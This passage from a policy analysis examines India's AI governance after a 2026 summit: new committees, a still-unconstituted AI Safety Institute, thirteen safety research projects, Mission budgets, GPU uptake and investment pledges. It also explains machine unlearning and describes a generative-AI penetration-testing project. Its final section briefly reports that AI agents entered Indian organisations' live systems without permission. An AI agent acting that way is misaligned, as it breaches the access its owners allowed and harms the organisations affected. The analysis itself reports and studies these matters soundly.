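MeitY's explanation for AIGEG does not rely on the summit. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, says the group gives formal effect to recommendations in the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, and IndiaAI cites the same two documents. The orders carry a file number from 2023, which suggests that MeitY handled them as part of its existing work on AI governance. The first proposal for an inter-ministerial committee also predates India's offer to host the summit.

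The summit's documents do not connect it to the committees either. In December 2025 Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that the summit would produce recommendations for "long-term AI governance objectives" rather than immediate binding rules, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Those recommendations could have included new national bodies, but the declaration proposed none, and by then the Guidelines had already recommended both committees.

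Some accounts overstate the connection between the summit and the new bodies. Nadkarni describes the bodies as putting into practice guidelines that India released during the summit, but MeitY had published them three months earlier. The mistake is understandable, since the backgrounder of 15 February also presents the Guidelines as a summit release. Presenting them again to an international audience was good publicity, and may have made it more embarrassing for MeitY not to carry out the recommendations.

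The case that the summit hastened the bodies' creation is stronger, but mostly indirect. MeitY appointed the Guidelines' drafters in July 2025, the same month Vaishnaw confirmed the summit date to Parliament, according to LatestLY's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*. If that deadline sped up the Guidelines, it probably also brought forward the bodies they recommended. But the ministry did not treat the summit as a deadline for creating the bodies. It had more than three months between the Guidelines and the summit's opening to issue two short orders, and it waited until April. Preparing for the summit may even have delayed the bodies, because the same officials were responsible for both.

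Other events were closer to the decision. The Economic Survey appeared in January and supplied a third of AIGEG's tasks. On 30 March a parliamentary committee presented a report on India's preparedness for AI and its regulatory framework, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*. The orders followed two weeks later, too short a gap to show that the report prompted them. The same caution applies to the summit, which opened eight weeks before the orders.

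On this evidence, the summit may have brought forward the creation of AIGEG and TPEC by some months, but it did not cause it. India would probably have created a coordinating group during 2026 or soon after even without the summit. The summit had the least influence on the economic tasks, because those came from Finance Ministry economists who were worried about Indian jobs.

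## The AI Safety Institute and the thirteen safety projects

AIGEG and TPEC can discuss a dangerous AI model, but neither has the staff to test one. The AI Governance Guidelines called for the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025, yet in October 2026 a senior official still described its formal creation as a future step. The IndiaAI Mission selected thirteen research projects under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar, all before the summit.

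### An institute without a known founding order

MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) said the Mission would incubate the institute. IndiaAI later explained that, under the hub-and-spoke design, each partner would set up its own "cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells and could change their tasks as needs changed. Its mandate covers research on Indian tools and benchmarks, frameworks for AI governance, training, and preparedness for "next-generation AI systems". The last item comes closest to frontier safety, but IndiaAI did not explain what preparedness would involve.

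IndiaAI invited applications from partners on 9 May 2025, with a one-month deadline that it later extended to 9 July. Almost any Indian organisation with technical expertise in AI could apply, including private universities, start-ups and government agencies. The contact address belonged to a MeitY fellow for the Global Partnership on AI, which suggests that the institute did not yet have its own office. No list of successful applicants is publicly known, so it is unclear whether any cell exists.

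The summit would have been a natural occasion to present the institute. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council some months beforehand, noted that it was not on the agenda and expected the Mission to demonstrate some of the thirteen projects instead. The government's Press Information Bureau still included the institute in what it called a "whole-of-government model" for AI, in a backgrounder issued the day before the summit.

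Official descriptions have differed on whether the institute has been set up. IndiaAI wrote in its 2025 call for partners that it "has been established", but in February 2026 the government described it as still being established. By 27 July, Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), which summarises a government release for civil service exam candidates, again described it as set up.

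On 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at MeitY, told a telecommunications conference that the Mission intended to add safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The phrase may be the reporter's paraphrase, but it has a fairly specific meaning in Indian government. MeitY's April orders creating AIGEG and TPEC both have "Constitution of" in their titles and specify each body's members and duties. The likeliest reading is that the institute had existed since 2025 as a decision and a heading in the Mission's plans, and that nobody had yet issued such an order for it.

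No such order had become public by early December, nor had any director, dedicated budget or permanent staff. The order, resources and output tests are therefore "not shown". The institute fails the causation test more clearly, because Vaishnaw announced it before India offered to host the summit. If the summit was a deadline for setting up the institute, MeitY did not meet it.

Money is a plausible reason for the delay, because the institute falls under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, whose Rs 20.46 crore also has to pay for the research projects over five years. Paperwork is an unlikely reason, because MeitY created AIGEG with an office memorandum.

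### How the Mission chose the projects

The Mission picked its first eight projects in October 2024, going by the date in NDTV's *Safe And Trusted Ai Pillar*. Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission* reports more than 2,000 proposals, so fewer than one in 250 were selected.

The second round opened on 10 December 2024. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports more than 400 proposals from universities, start-ups, research organisations and civil society groups. A committee drawn from several sectors evaluated them, and the Mission announced five winners in October 2025.

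The five winning projects cover a narrower range of topics than the call, which also included ethical frameworks and risk assessment. Three detect deepfakes, and none deals with watermarking. IndiaAI also has an undated *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, which may have been part of this round or added later. No project is publicly known to have been chosen specifically through it.

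Universities and technical institutes lead most of the projects, some with government partners. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which sets technical standards for telecoms, joined three first-round projects, which could help those teams turn their research into official standards. Himachal Pradesh's forensic service is a partner in one of the deepfake projects, so its investigators could try the tool on real evidence.

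### Do any of the thirteen address frontier safety?

A project clearly counts as frontier safety work if that is its published aim. The table marks a project "possible" if it works on general-purpose models and its methods could be used for frontier safety, but its stated aim does not mention severe harm. The first eight entries come from the annex to MeitY's January 2025 release, and the other five come from the Press Information Bureau's announcement.

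| Institutions | Subject | Frontier safety? |
|---|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models | Possible |
| IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data to reduce bias | No |
| NIT Raipur | Bias in medical AI | No |
| DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable AI for security in crowds | No |
| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Privacy-preserving training that resists attacks | No |
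| IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Fairness certification | No |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with citizens | No |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, transparency and risk assessment for language models | Possible |
| IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, deepfake detection | No |
| IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | AI Vishleshak, detection of deepfakes and forged signatures | No |
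| IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of fake voices | No |
| Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Gender bias in language models for farming | No |
| Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, penetration testing of generative AI | Possible |

By this count, none of the thirteen is clearly frontier safety, three are possible and ten are not.

Anvil has perhaps the most direct potential use. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anvil's published description would fit testing whether someone can trick a language model into writing malware. It would equally fit testing whether a bank's chatbot reveals customers' details, which matters to the bank but is ordinary security work.

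Track-LLM is the weakest of the three possible cases. Its team wants to fill gaps in existing methods for testing how organisations deploy language models in particular applications. A hospital might use the result to decide whether a chatbot is reliable enough for patients, without learning anything about dangerous capabilities in the underlying model.

The three deepfake projects are the most debatable exclusions. They are left out because people can make good fakes with cheap, specialised tools, and a detector does nothing to limit what a frontier model can do. But a convincing fake of a prime minister during a military crisis could do severe damage, and criminals use cloned voices for fraud. Adding all three to the possible group would bring it to six, with still no clear case.

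The Pune project is a less obvious fit for a safety programme. Its team is building models that analyse human activity in crowded places and give results security staff can interpret. The models could help prevent a crush at a festival, but they are also surveillance tools, and the Economic Survey called for strict limits on those.

### How machine unlearning works

IIT Jodhpur's unlearning project shows how hard it can be to classify this research. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large part of the web and later finds that the data included instructions for making a virus more transmissible. Deleting the documents from the training data does not help, because their influence is already spread across the model's billions of parameters. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which is very expensive for a large model.

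Unlearning tries to get close to the same result at a fraction of the cost. A common method has four steps:

1. *Choose what to forget and what to keep.* Developers put the virus instructions in a "forget set" and ordinary biology, along with other useful text, in a "retain set".
2. *Measure what the model knows.* They calculate its loss on each set, a number showing how badly it predicts the text. At this stage the loss is low on both.
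3. *Adjust the parameters.* They change the model so that its loss rises on the forget set and stays low on the retain set. One way is to minimise L_retain − λL_forget, where each L is the loss on one set and λ sets how much weight to give to forgetting.
4. *Test the result.* They ask about the forgotten material directly, in different words and in other languages, and check that the model still does well on everything else. The ideal comparison is a model retrained without the forget set.

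Most of the difficulty is in the third step. If λ is too small, the model retains the instructions, and if it is too large, the model may lose the ordinary virology that a vaccine researcher needs. The loss on the forget set can also keep rising indefinitely, so developers have to cap it or stop training early, before the model starts producing nonsense.

According to MeitY, the Jodhpur team is to address this trade-off by developing a new method for targeted unlearning in open-source generative models that harms their general performance as little as possible. MeitY does not specify the method. Ray calls the work a unique contribution to the field but cites no results.

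The project is more relevant to severe harm because it uses open-source models. Anyone can download such a model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it would be harder to misuse if it lacked the dangerous knowledge. This protection is limited because someone with the model's files can also retrain it on the missing material. If the knowledge was not thoroughly removed, a small amount of retraining may restore most of it.

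Whether the team's work counts as frontier safety will depend largely on what it puts in the forget set. The same technique can remove a person's medical records, a copyrighted novel or a racist stereotype. Removing any of these is a good reason to study unlearning, but MeitY's description does not indicate which one the team has in mind.

### Money, results and the count since the summit

Neither MeitY nor the Press Information Bureau gave the size of any project's grant when announcing the selections. Dividing the pillar's whole budget by thirteen gives about Rs 1.6 crore per project over five years. The real average is probably lower, since that budget also covers guidelines, tools and the institute. That amount can support a few researchers for several years, but it would pay for little testing of frontier models, which takes specialists in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

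In June 2025 Kavita Bhatia, then the Mission's chief operating officer, promised four finished tools for tasks such as reducing bias, evaluating risk and assessing fairness. Elets eGov's *India to Roll Out Four Responsible AI Solutions on AIKosh This September* (2025) reports that they were to appear between September and December on AIKosh, the Mission's platform for sharing datasets and models. Shortly before the summit, however, Storyboard18 reported that all thirteen projects were still under development.

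A tool that met Bhatia's timetable would predate the summit, so it would not count towards the output test. Results published since February 2026 are "not shown" for any of the projects. Some may exist, because university researchers often publish papers without a ministry announcing them, but the Mission does not appear to have published a combined account of the thirteen teams' findings.

There were eight projects in October 2024 and thirteen in October 2025. There were still thirteen when the summit opened, and the government's total was the same in July 2026 and when Shrivastava spoke that October, so the summit added none. The summit also explains little of the earlier increase, because the second call opened two months before Modi offered to host.

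The projects can still pass some of the tests. They have named teams, and the Mission selected them for support, though the grant agreements and payments are not public. Any new projects now seem to depend on the institute being formally constituted, since Shrivastava linked the two.

### Has India produced an AI safety benchmark?

At the same conference in October, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that the world's most populous country "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". Vatsa added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks that Indians developed independently. The complaint carries some weight because Vatsa's institute is involved in two of the thirteen projects, more than most other participants.

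The first claim is too strong if taken literally. In 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, a benchmark that tests language models in English and Hindi for stereotypes about caste, religion, gender and other characteristics. An American or European test would probably miss many of these stereotypes, particularly those about caste. IndiaAI and MeitY treat bias as part of safe and trusted AI, so by the government's definition India had produced at least one safety benchmark.

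The Mission is also supporting a project in which Digital Futures Lab and Karya are to build a public benchmark for gender bias in language models that advise farmers. Such a model might assume that a farmer asking about a loan is a man and give a woman less useful advice. If the finished benchmark were published, it would be a second counterexample, but no published version is known so far.

Vatsa's claim is easier to defend if "safety" means severe harm. Neither IndiBias nor the farming benchmark tests whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and none of the thirteen projects has the stated aim of producing such a test. A single Indian benchmark of this kind would prove Vatsa wrong. A university may have published one without much notice, but there is no well-known example.

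The second claim, about use, may matter more, because a benchmark has little effect on safety until developers run it and report the scores. The language commitments companies made at the summit give them a reason to try Indian tests, but they can choose which tests to use. A national institute could officially back a good university benchmark, and developing Indian benchmarks is already the first item in the AI Safety Institute's mandate.

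### One institute or a network of universities

Debate over what kind of institute India needed began before the government announced one. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that a national body could supply the expertise and institutional backing that Indian safety work lacked. They expected companies to support it because good testing might reduce pressure for burdensome regulation and make it easier to sell the same product in several countries.

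Britain's experience supports their case. Its institute had tested five models by June 2024 despite having no regulatory powers. Companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to one government body with secure premises than to a dozen universities, each with its own rules and visiting researchers. A permanent staff also learns from one test to the next, while a research team may break up when its grant ends.

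A national body can also represent the country abroad. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to build an international network of safety institutes. India was not among them, although it had joined the broader ministerial statement. Sahiba hoped India's institute would be the first in the Global South and would bring the needs of emerging economies into that network. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* still warned that if India waited, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

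Part of this case is about domestic standards. In The Pioneer's *India risks becoming an AI rule-taker unless it builds standards fast*, a physicist at the University of North Carolina argues that India has talented people and a growing industry but no unified safety standards or audit framework. Thirteen separate research teams are unlikely to produce either. The fairness project is developing its own three-step certification process, and somebody would have to decide whether Indian companies should use it.

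A university network also has advantages. India's AI researchers already work in universities across the country, close to the hospitals, farms and languages they study. A network can rely on the laboratories and salaries that universities already fund, which suits a small budget. It can also drop a weak partner without closing a national institution. The thousands of proposals in the Mission's first round suggest that there was plenty of interest.

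Singapore's government designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national safety institute. India could do the same with a body such as the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, and other universities could still take on specialised work. The centre would need its own money and a clear task, but MeitY would not have to build a new organisation.

The evidence since 2025 favours even a small central institute with permanent staff over a network without a functioning centre. The Mission filled the spokes of its hub-and-spoke design with research projects, but largely let applicants and an evaluation committee choose the subjects. It got useful proposals on bias and deepfakes, but no project whose stated purpose is to test frontier models for severe harm. A working hub would have had staff responsible for noticing that gap and assigning a team to fill it.

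The network that IndiaAI described has not been fairly tested, because no partner cell is known to have started work. A national institute with the same Rs 20 crore might also have achieved little. The universities have shown that they can take on projects without a new national laboratory, but since January 2025 India has lacked a body with the authority and staff to decide which tests the country needs, negotiate access to the models and keep the work going when a grant runs out.

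## Research partnerships, public money and investment pledges

The thirteen safety projects share a five-year budget of Rs 20.46 crore, or about $2.2 million. At the close of the summit, Vaishnaw announced private infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion. The pledges cover data centres and power supply, some over almost a decade, and companies can delay or drop them. The IndiaAI Mission's public budget is far smaller, but the government sets it every year and eventually publishes what it spent. Agreements with individual research teams usually involve the least money, though they can directly fund researchers and models.

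### Research agreements and model developers

Rai lists "collaborative research initiatives focused on AI safety and cybersecurity" among the summit's significant announcements, and mentions partnerships between telecom firms, cybersecurity companies and research institutions. He doesn't name the partners or give any sums or signing dates. Without those details, nobody can check whether an initiative later hired a researcher or published a paper, so the order, resources and output tests are all "not shown".

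The Mission's agreements with developers of Indian AI models have a better record. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which covers a minister's reply to Parliament, reports that the Mission had selected 20 proposals by August. Twelve were for large multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property.

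The government may also receive a small stake in Sarvam in exchange for subsidised computing. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that the government was about to acquire the stake through convertible instruments, which can later turn into shares. At the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's funding round, a 1–2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

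The table covers five agreements between public bodies and model developers, and one between two companies.

| Parties | Purpose | Known terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, Sarvam | Large language models | Subsidised computing; planned government stake of 1–2% | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| IndiaAI Mission, Gnani.AI | Speech models | Subsidised computing; sum not known | Speech-to-speech model |
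| IndiaAI Mission, Avataar AI | Video models | Subsidised computing; sum not known | Video-generation model |
| Government, BharatGen (IIT Bombay) | Models for Indian languages | Rs 235.16 crore in separate funding, plus subsidised computing | Multilingual models |
| IndiaAI Mission, Chariot Artificial Intelligence | Language and speech models | Sum not known | Chariot-1 models, November 2026 |
| Tata Consultancy Services, OpenAI | Data centre | 100 megawatts at first, up to 1 gigawatt; sum not known | Not shown |

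The signing dates of the first five agreements are "not shown", but the summit probably caused none of them. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis published on 3 February 2026 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, already lists Sarvam, Gnani.AI, Avataar AI and BharatGen among the recipients of computing subsidies. Chariot was one of the first four teams the Mission selected, so its agreement very likely predates the summit too. Tata and OpenAI did announce their agreement at the summit. It covers infrastructure, though the building may be used for research involving OpenAI's models and customers.

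Only BharatGen is led from a university. For university research in general, the more important source of money is the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a public body that gives grants across many fields. Its planned funding is Rs 50,000 crore over five years, including Rs 14,000 crore from the central government. The remaining 72% is supposed to come from companies, philanthropists, international bodies and other donors. The summit brought together many technology executives and was a good opportunity to raise some of that money, but no contribution has been shown to result from it.

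The foundation also houses a Research, Development and Innovation fund of Rs 1 lakh crore (one trillion rupees) over six years, which covers AI along with energy, biotechnology and other fields. The fund is a poor source of money for safety research because it provides loans and equity, and only for technologies that have reached at least readiness level 4, roughly a version that works in the laboratory. A start-up with a crop-monitoring product could repay such a loan, but a team that tests whether models can help someone make a pathogen would have few paying customers.

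### What the Mission budgeted and spent

India's financial year runs from April to March. The government publishes a budget estimate before the year begins, a revised estimate near its end and the actual spending a year later. The first year's estimates come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*, and the other figures come from Takshashila Institution.

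| Financial year | Budget estimate (Rs crore) | Revised estimate (Rs crore) | Actual spending (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not known |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not known | Not known |

The Mission spent 3.5% of its original budget in its first full year, partly because it started slowly. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to Parliament, shows that bidding to supply the processors closed only on 28 November 2024, four months before the end of the financial year. Rajani Ashokrao Patil, a member of Parliament, had asked how much of the money each pillar had used. The ministry gave the planned split between pillars but no spending figures.

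The 2026–27 budget, published on 1 February 2026, two weeks before the summit, cut the Mission's allocation to Rs 1,000 crore from the Rs 2,000 crore originally budgeted for 2025–26. telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reports that officials called the cut deliberate, while experts warned that India needed higher and steadier public investment. The new allocation was still 25% more than the Rs 800 crore the Mission had expected to use in 2025–26.

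The first year's actual spending, the second year's revised estimate and the third year's budget add up to about Rs 1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the Mission's five-year total. To spend the rest on schedule, the Mission would need about Rs 4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times its 2026–27 budget.

Accounts of the money already paid out differ. Takshashila Institution reports that more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies had been "disbursed" by February 2026, but the first year's spending and the second year's revised estimate total only Rs 819 crore. The larger figure probably includes subsidies the Mission had approved but not yet paid. Outlook Respawn (2026), a less reliable source that cites government data, puts the amount released at about Rs 400 crore.

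### 38,000 processors and too few users

The Mission's most visible achievement is its stock of graphics processors, or GPUs, which had reached 38,000 by December 2025 against an original target of 10,000, according to the Press Information Bureau. Private companies own the processors and rent time on them through the Mission's portal at subsidised prices. At the summit, Vaishnaw described the arrangement as treating computing power "as a public good" and promised another 20,000 GPUs, according to Open Magazine's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026). Singh's Carnegie India collection mentions a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

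These totals may include processors that users cannot yet rent. Earlier, when the Mission had approved 34,333 GPUs, companies had installed about 17,300 of them, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Two suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, later fell behind schedule on installation.

Much of the available capacity was also idle. Two weeks after the summit, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users had taken up only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal. It attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Outlook Respawn also cites strict eligibility rules, uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on some leases for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular task). Researchers who aren't sure they can keep the GPUs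 may reasonably decide not to start long experiments.

By August, the Mission had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with a combined 9.3 million GPU hours. All 38,000 processors could supply that in about ten days. Each project gets an average of roughly 39,000 hours, equivalent to running four to five GPUs for a year. That is useful for a university group but far too little to train a large model.

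The 9.3 million hours probably exclude most of the time that the model developers received. They received over 85% of the subsidies, according to the Takshashila Institution, or more than Rs 935 crore. That sum would buy about 80 million GPU hours at the average price of about Rs 115 per hour in the first three bidding rounds. A handful of developers therefore seem to have received much more computing time than all the ordinary research and start-up projects combined.

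Eight months after the summit, a senior official acknowledged in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to customers worldwide at commercial rather than subsidised prices. Some of the idle time could have gone to researchers in poorer countries through MAITRI.

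The same officials described a new bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, half the number Vaishnaw had promised. Even if suppliers installed all of them by the end of 2026, the total would be about 48,000, less than half the target of 100,000. Under the new terms, the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and allocate it to users. This would give suppliers a steady income and help them attract investors, but the government would pay for any hours nobody wanted.

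It could also be very expensive. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years would supply 438 million GPU-hours, which at Rs 115 an hour would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire computing budget of Rs 4,563 crore. Suppliers might accept a much lower price in return for a guaranteed buyer, and the contracts may not cover every hour. But unless the price falls substantially, the government will need to buy less time, take money from other pillars or enlarge the programme.

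*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that the Mission is spending on the wrong thing, because computing power gets cheaper every year without public help and processors soon become outdated. India's real advantage is its languages, 22 of which are officially recognised in the constitution, yet the Mission planned to spend only about 2% of its budget on datasets. Some subsidy for computing makes sense, since a start-up that needs to train a model this year cannot wait for prices to fall. But the first 38,000 processors attracted so few users that there is a good case for spending more of any future funding on data.

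By August the government had also issued a purchase order for its own computing system, capable of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 quintillion calculations a second), at a government data centre in Delhi. The order meets two of the tests for what lasts because it is formal and funded. Delivery and any connection with the summit are both "not shown".

### Mission 2.0 and Chariot-1

*AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw said at the summit that a second phase of the Mission was coming. This phase would focus on research and development and on more shared computing, according to Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*. Cabinet approval and a budget for this "Mission 2.0" have not been shown. In October, Business Standard still described the new GPU round as part of the original Rs 10,372 crore programme.

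The original programme was still producing results. On 26 November 2026, S. Krishnan of MeitY launched Chariot-1, a language model and a text-to-speech model that Chariot Artificial Intelligence trained from scratch in India. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes three techniques used in the models.

The first, IndicShift, changes how a model reads Indian scripts. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and most tokenisers were built mainly around English, so they cut Hindi or Tamil into many small fragments. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, which lets the model use similarities between languages that look different on the page. Indian text that takes 1,000 tokens with OpenAI's tokeniser can take as few as 400 with IndicShift. Developers pay for computing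 roughly by the token, so the model is cheaper to run. The team also reports a 5–8% improvement on Indian languages for the same amount of computing.

The second, Nested Training, produces models of three sizes together, for data centres, laptops and phones. The team found this 62% faster than training each size separately. Chariot released IndicShift as open source, so other Indian developers can use it even if Chariot has few customers for its own models.

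Chariot-1 shows that the Mission's support for Indian models has produced output. It is weaker evidence that funding continued after February, because IANS gives no funding figure and the Mission might have allotted the processors well before the summit. Together with the launch, the 237 computing projects, the planned stake in Sarvam and the October bidding round are stronger evidence of continued funding. The summit deserves little credit for any of this, since the Mission had selected Chariot's team earlier and already had a five-year plan.

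The launch announcement focused on languages, speed and cost, and IANS mentions no test for severe harm. Such a test would have been less urgent for Chariot-1 than for a leading American or Chinese model. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, says India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls". Chariot-1 is better seen as a contribution to efficient multilingual AI than as an answer to that criticism.

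### What the $250 billion counts

During the summit week, the government's figure for AI investment in India changed from a forecast to a total of pledges. On 17 February, the Press Information Bureau reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion to flow into Indian AI over the next two years. Three days later, he announced that commitments had already passed $250 billion, according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*. Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026) reports that the $250 billion covered data centres, computing capacity, digital connectivity and power systems. Vaishnaw counted a further $20 billion for venture capital and advanced technology separately.

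The largest publicly reported pledges are these, with dates for the American companies from Fortune (2026).

| Company | Pledge | Period | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | $110 billion | Seven years | At the summit |
| Adani Enterprises | $100 billion | By 2035 | At the summit |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Before the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | December 2025 |
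| Google | $15 billion | Five years | October 2025 |

These five add up to $277.5 billion, so the official total may have left out all or part of some of them. Reliance and Adani alone account for $210 billion, equal to 84% of $250 billion, so the total depends heavily on the long-term plans of two Indian conglomerates. Singh's collection includes Google's $15 billion among the summit's announcements, although Google had pledged it four months earlier.

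If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, they would invest roughly $50 billion in the first two years, about a quarter of what they promised. Actual construction spending is less even, but most of the $200 billion expected within two years would need to come from other sources.

Pledges continued after the summit. In July 2026 Amazon added $13 billion, for a planned total of $48 billion, according to Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026). Amazon is probably serious about investing, since it raised its pledge five months after the publicity had ended. By October, Rhodium Group had counted more than $300 billion in commitments over the previous year.

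It is much harder to find out what companies have built, because money spent and buildings completed are "not shown" for the summit pledges. A large data centre can take years to build, so this is no sign of failure after only ten months. A long-term ambition can also easily look like a current project. Singh's collection describes the agreement between Tata and OpenAI as a 1-gigawatt data centre, but Rai explains that the first phase is for a tenth of that, 100 megawatts. At the typical Indian development cost of $7 per watt, that phase would cost about $700 million, probably excluding the processors.

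### Who gains from the data centres

The government argues that India creates a great deal of data but has few places to process it. Adarsh Ranjan, in Singh's collection, says India accounts for nearly 20% of the world's data but only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. More domestic capacity would keep sensitive data under Indian law and give developers the infrastructure they need. Vaishnaw also stressed that the world's confidence in India's role in AI, shown by the pledges, mattered more than the numbers. Rai expects jobs in engineering, research and hardware manufacturing, and thinks other South Asian countries could use the infrastructure too.

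There is solid evidence that India is an attractive place to build data centres. Rhodium Group ranks Mumbai as the second-cheapest major data-centre hub in the world, after Shanghai, and expects India's operating capacity to at least triple within three years. In the February 2026 budget, the government also announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies. That policy, low construction costs and the earlier American pledges explain the boom better than the summit does. Reliance and Adani may have saved their announcements for the summit, but neither is likely to have planned $100 billion of spending because of it.

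Sceptics doubt that India will use much of what companies build. Vismay Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reports that 23.1% of American firms pay for AI tools, compared with 3.5% of Indian firms. Private investment in Indian AI more than tripled in 2025 but reached only $4.1 billion. At that rate, the separate pledge of $20 billion for venture capital and advanced technology equals almost five years of investment. The 2025 figure is not directly comparable with decades of spending on buildings and power supply.

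Rhodium Group concludes that the new data centres will mainly serve foreign customers. This fits the government's aims, since Vaishnaw said at the summit that he wanted the world's data processed in India. But state governments have offered cheap land, power and tax concessions partly in exchange for jobs, and Rhodium argues that the industry cannot create as many as it promised. It expects voters to press the states to change the terms, though it considers the national tax holiday less likely to change.

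Data centres also face considerable practical obstacles. A single one can need 30 to 40 separate approvals. India has plenty of solar power, but data centres also need electricity at night, and in the second quarter of 2026 solar plants had to forgo 11% of their potential output because the grid could not carry it.

Water may be a harder problem, because most existing data centres are in cities that are already short of it. Ranjan puts average use at 25.5 million litres per megawatt a year. At that rate, the first phase of the Tata and OpenAI centre would use about 2.5 billion litres a year, and India's roughly 960 megawatts of data centres would use about 24 billion. His national estimate for 2025 is about six times higher, at 150 billion litres, perhaps because it includes water used elsewhere, such as in power stations. Ranjan wants binding rules on water and energy use before companies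 build, which seems sensible even if the true total is nearer 24 billion litres.

For Indian research, what matters most is who gets to use the processors. A laboratory gains little from a nearby data centre if it cannot afford the commercial price. The Mission's portal reserves subsidised time for students, researchers and start-ups, but a private pledge helps them only if its terms include something similar or the extra supply lowers prices.

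### The share that went to safety

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar was to receive 0.2% of the Mission's planned budget, but its share of actual spending is unknown because the yearly figures are not broken down by pillar. If it received 0.2% of the Rs 1,819 crore for the first three years, it would have about Rs 3.6 crore, or roughly $30,000 for each of thirteen projects if divided equally. The actual amount could be higher, because the Mission may have paid these small grants faster than the rest of its budget.

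None of the thirteen projects clearly aims at frontier safety, so no funding can be identified as going to it. If the pillar's whole budget were split equally among the thirteen, the three that might qualify would receive about Rs 4.7 crore (roughly $500,000) over five years, or 0.05% of the Mission's budget. Counting all of that as frontier safety funding assumes that all their work turns out to be relevant.

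Nobody can calculate from the public record what share of foundations' giving to Indian AI went to safety, because both the total and the safety portion are unknown. Public funding for safety is so small that a single gift of about Rs 84 crore ($9 million), entirely for safety, would raise the safety share of the Mission's budget and the gift combined from 0.2% to 1%.

The Mission could also help safety researchers without a new grant programme by giving them time on its processors. Time worth 1% of the computing budget would amount to Rs 46 crore, more than twice the budget of the entire safety pillar. Researchers could test whether open models give dangerous help in Indian languages, or whether their safeguards are easy to remove. Testing the most capable closed models would still require access from the companies that own them, but enough GPUs were idle for Indian laboratories to begin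 with open models.

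## Government action on frontier risk after the summit

On 19 December 2025, two months before the summit, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. On 23 October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw said India now needed a law because of the risks of AI. Between the two statements, the American developer Anthropic restricted access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and AI agents entered the live systems of Indian organisations without permission. By early December the government had issued several warnings and a set of audit guidelines. It had also promised a consultation paper on regulation, but the paper was late.

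### Before Mythos

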